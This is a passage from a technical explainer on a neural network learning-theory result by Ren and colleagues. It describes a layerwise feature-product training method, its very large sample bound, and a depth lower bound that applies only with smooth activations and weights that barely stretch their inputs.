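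Ren and colleagues turn this into a training method. Each layer of their network receives the original inputs and the features the previous layer kept, and forms all products of at most two of them. For d = 1,024, that is about 2.1 million candidates per layer, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ possible products of inputs. The method fits the weight of one candidate at a time by gradient descent, sets small weights to zero, and passes on only the features with non-zero weights. If two candidates are the same product, the first gets the whole coefficient and the second stays at zero, so the duplicate is not passed on.

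The running time and the number of samples are polynomial in d, but the polynomial is very large. For d = 1,024 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the formula gives around 10³⁶ samples per layer, ignoring its unspecified constant.

The proof of the lower bound replaces each activation in a constant-depth network with a low-degree polynomial, so the whole network is close to a polynomial of degree far below √d. Such a polynomial cannot capture any product of √d or more inputs, because different products are uncorrelated. At least a third of the target's mean square comes from products of that length or longer, so the root-mean-square error is at least ¼, whereas always outputting zero gives an error of 1.

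This argument needs smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, so it does not cover ReLU. It also needs weight matrices that hardly stretch their inputs. With two hidden layers and input dimension d, the largest allowed stretch is below d^(1/4096), which is about 1.003 when d is a million. The limit does not reach 2 until d is at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. Standard random initialisation keeps the stretch constant as d grows, so it satisfies the condition only in networks too large for anyone to build. The theorem therefore does not apply to constant-depth networks with ordinary weights at ordinary sizes.

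Their method is also far from the way people usually train networks. It multiplies features directly, trains one layer at a time and selects features by a hard threshold. Ren and colleagues show how to convert the trained model into a standard network with two more layers, but they leave open whether training all its layers together by gradient descent would find the same features.
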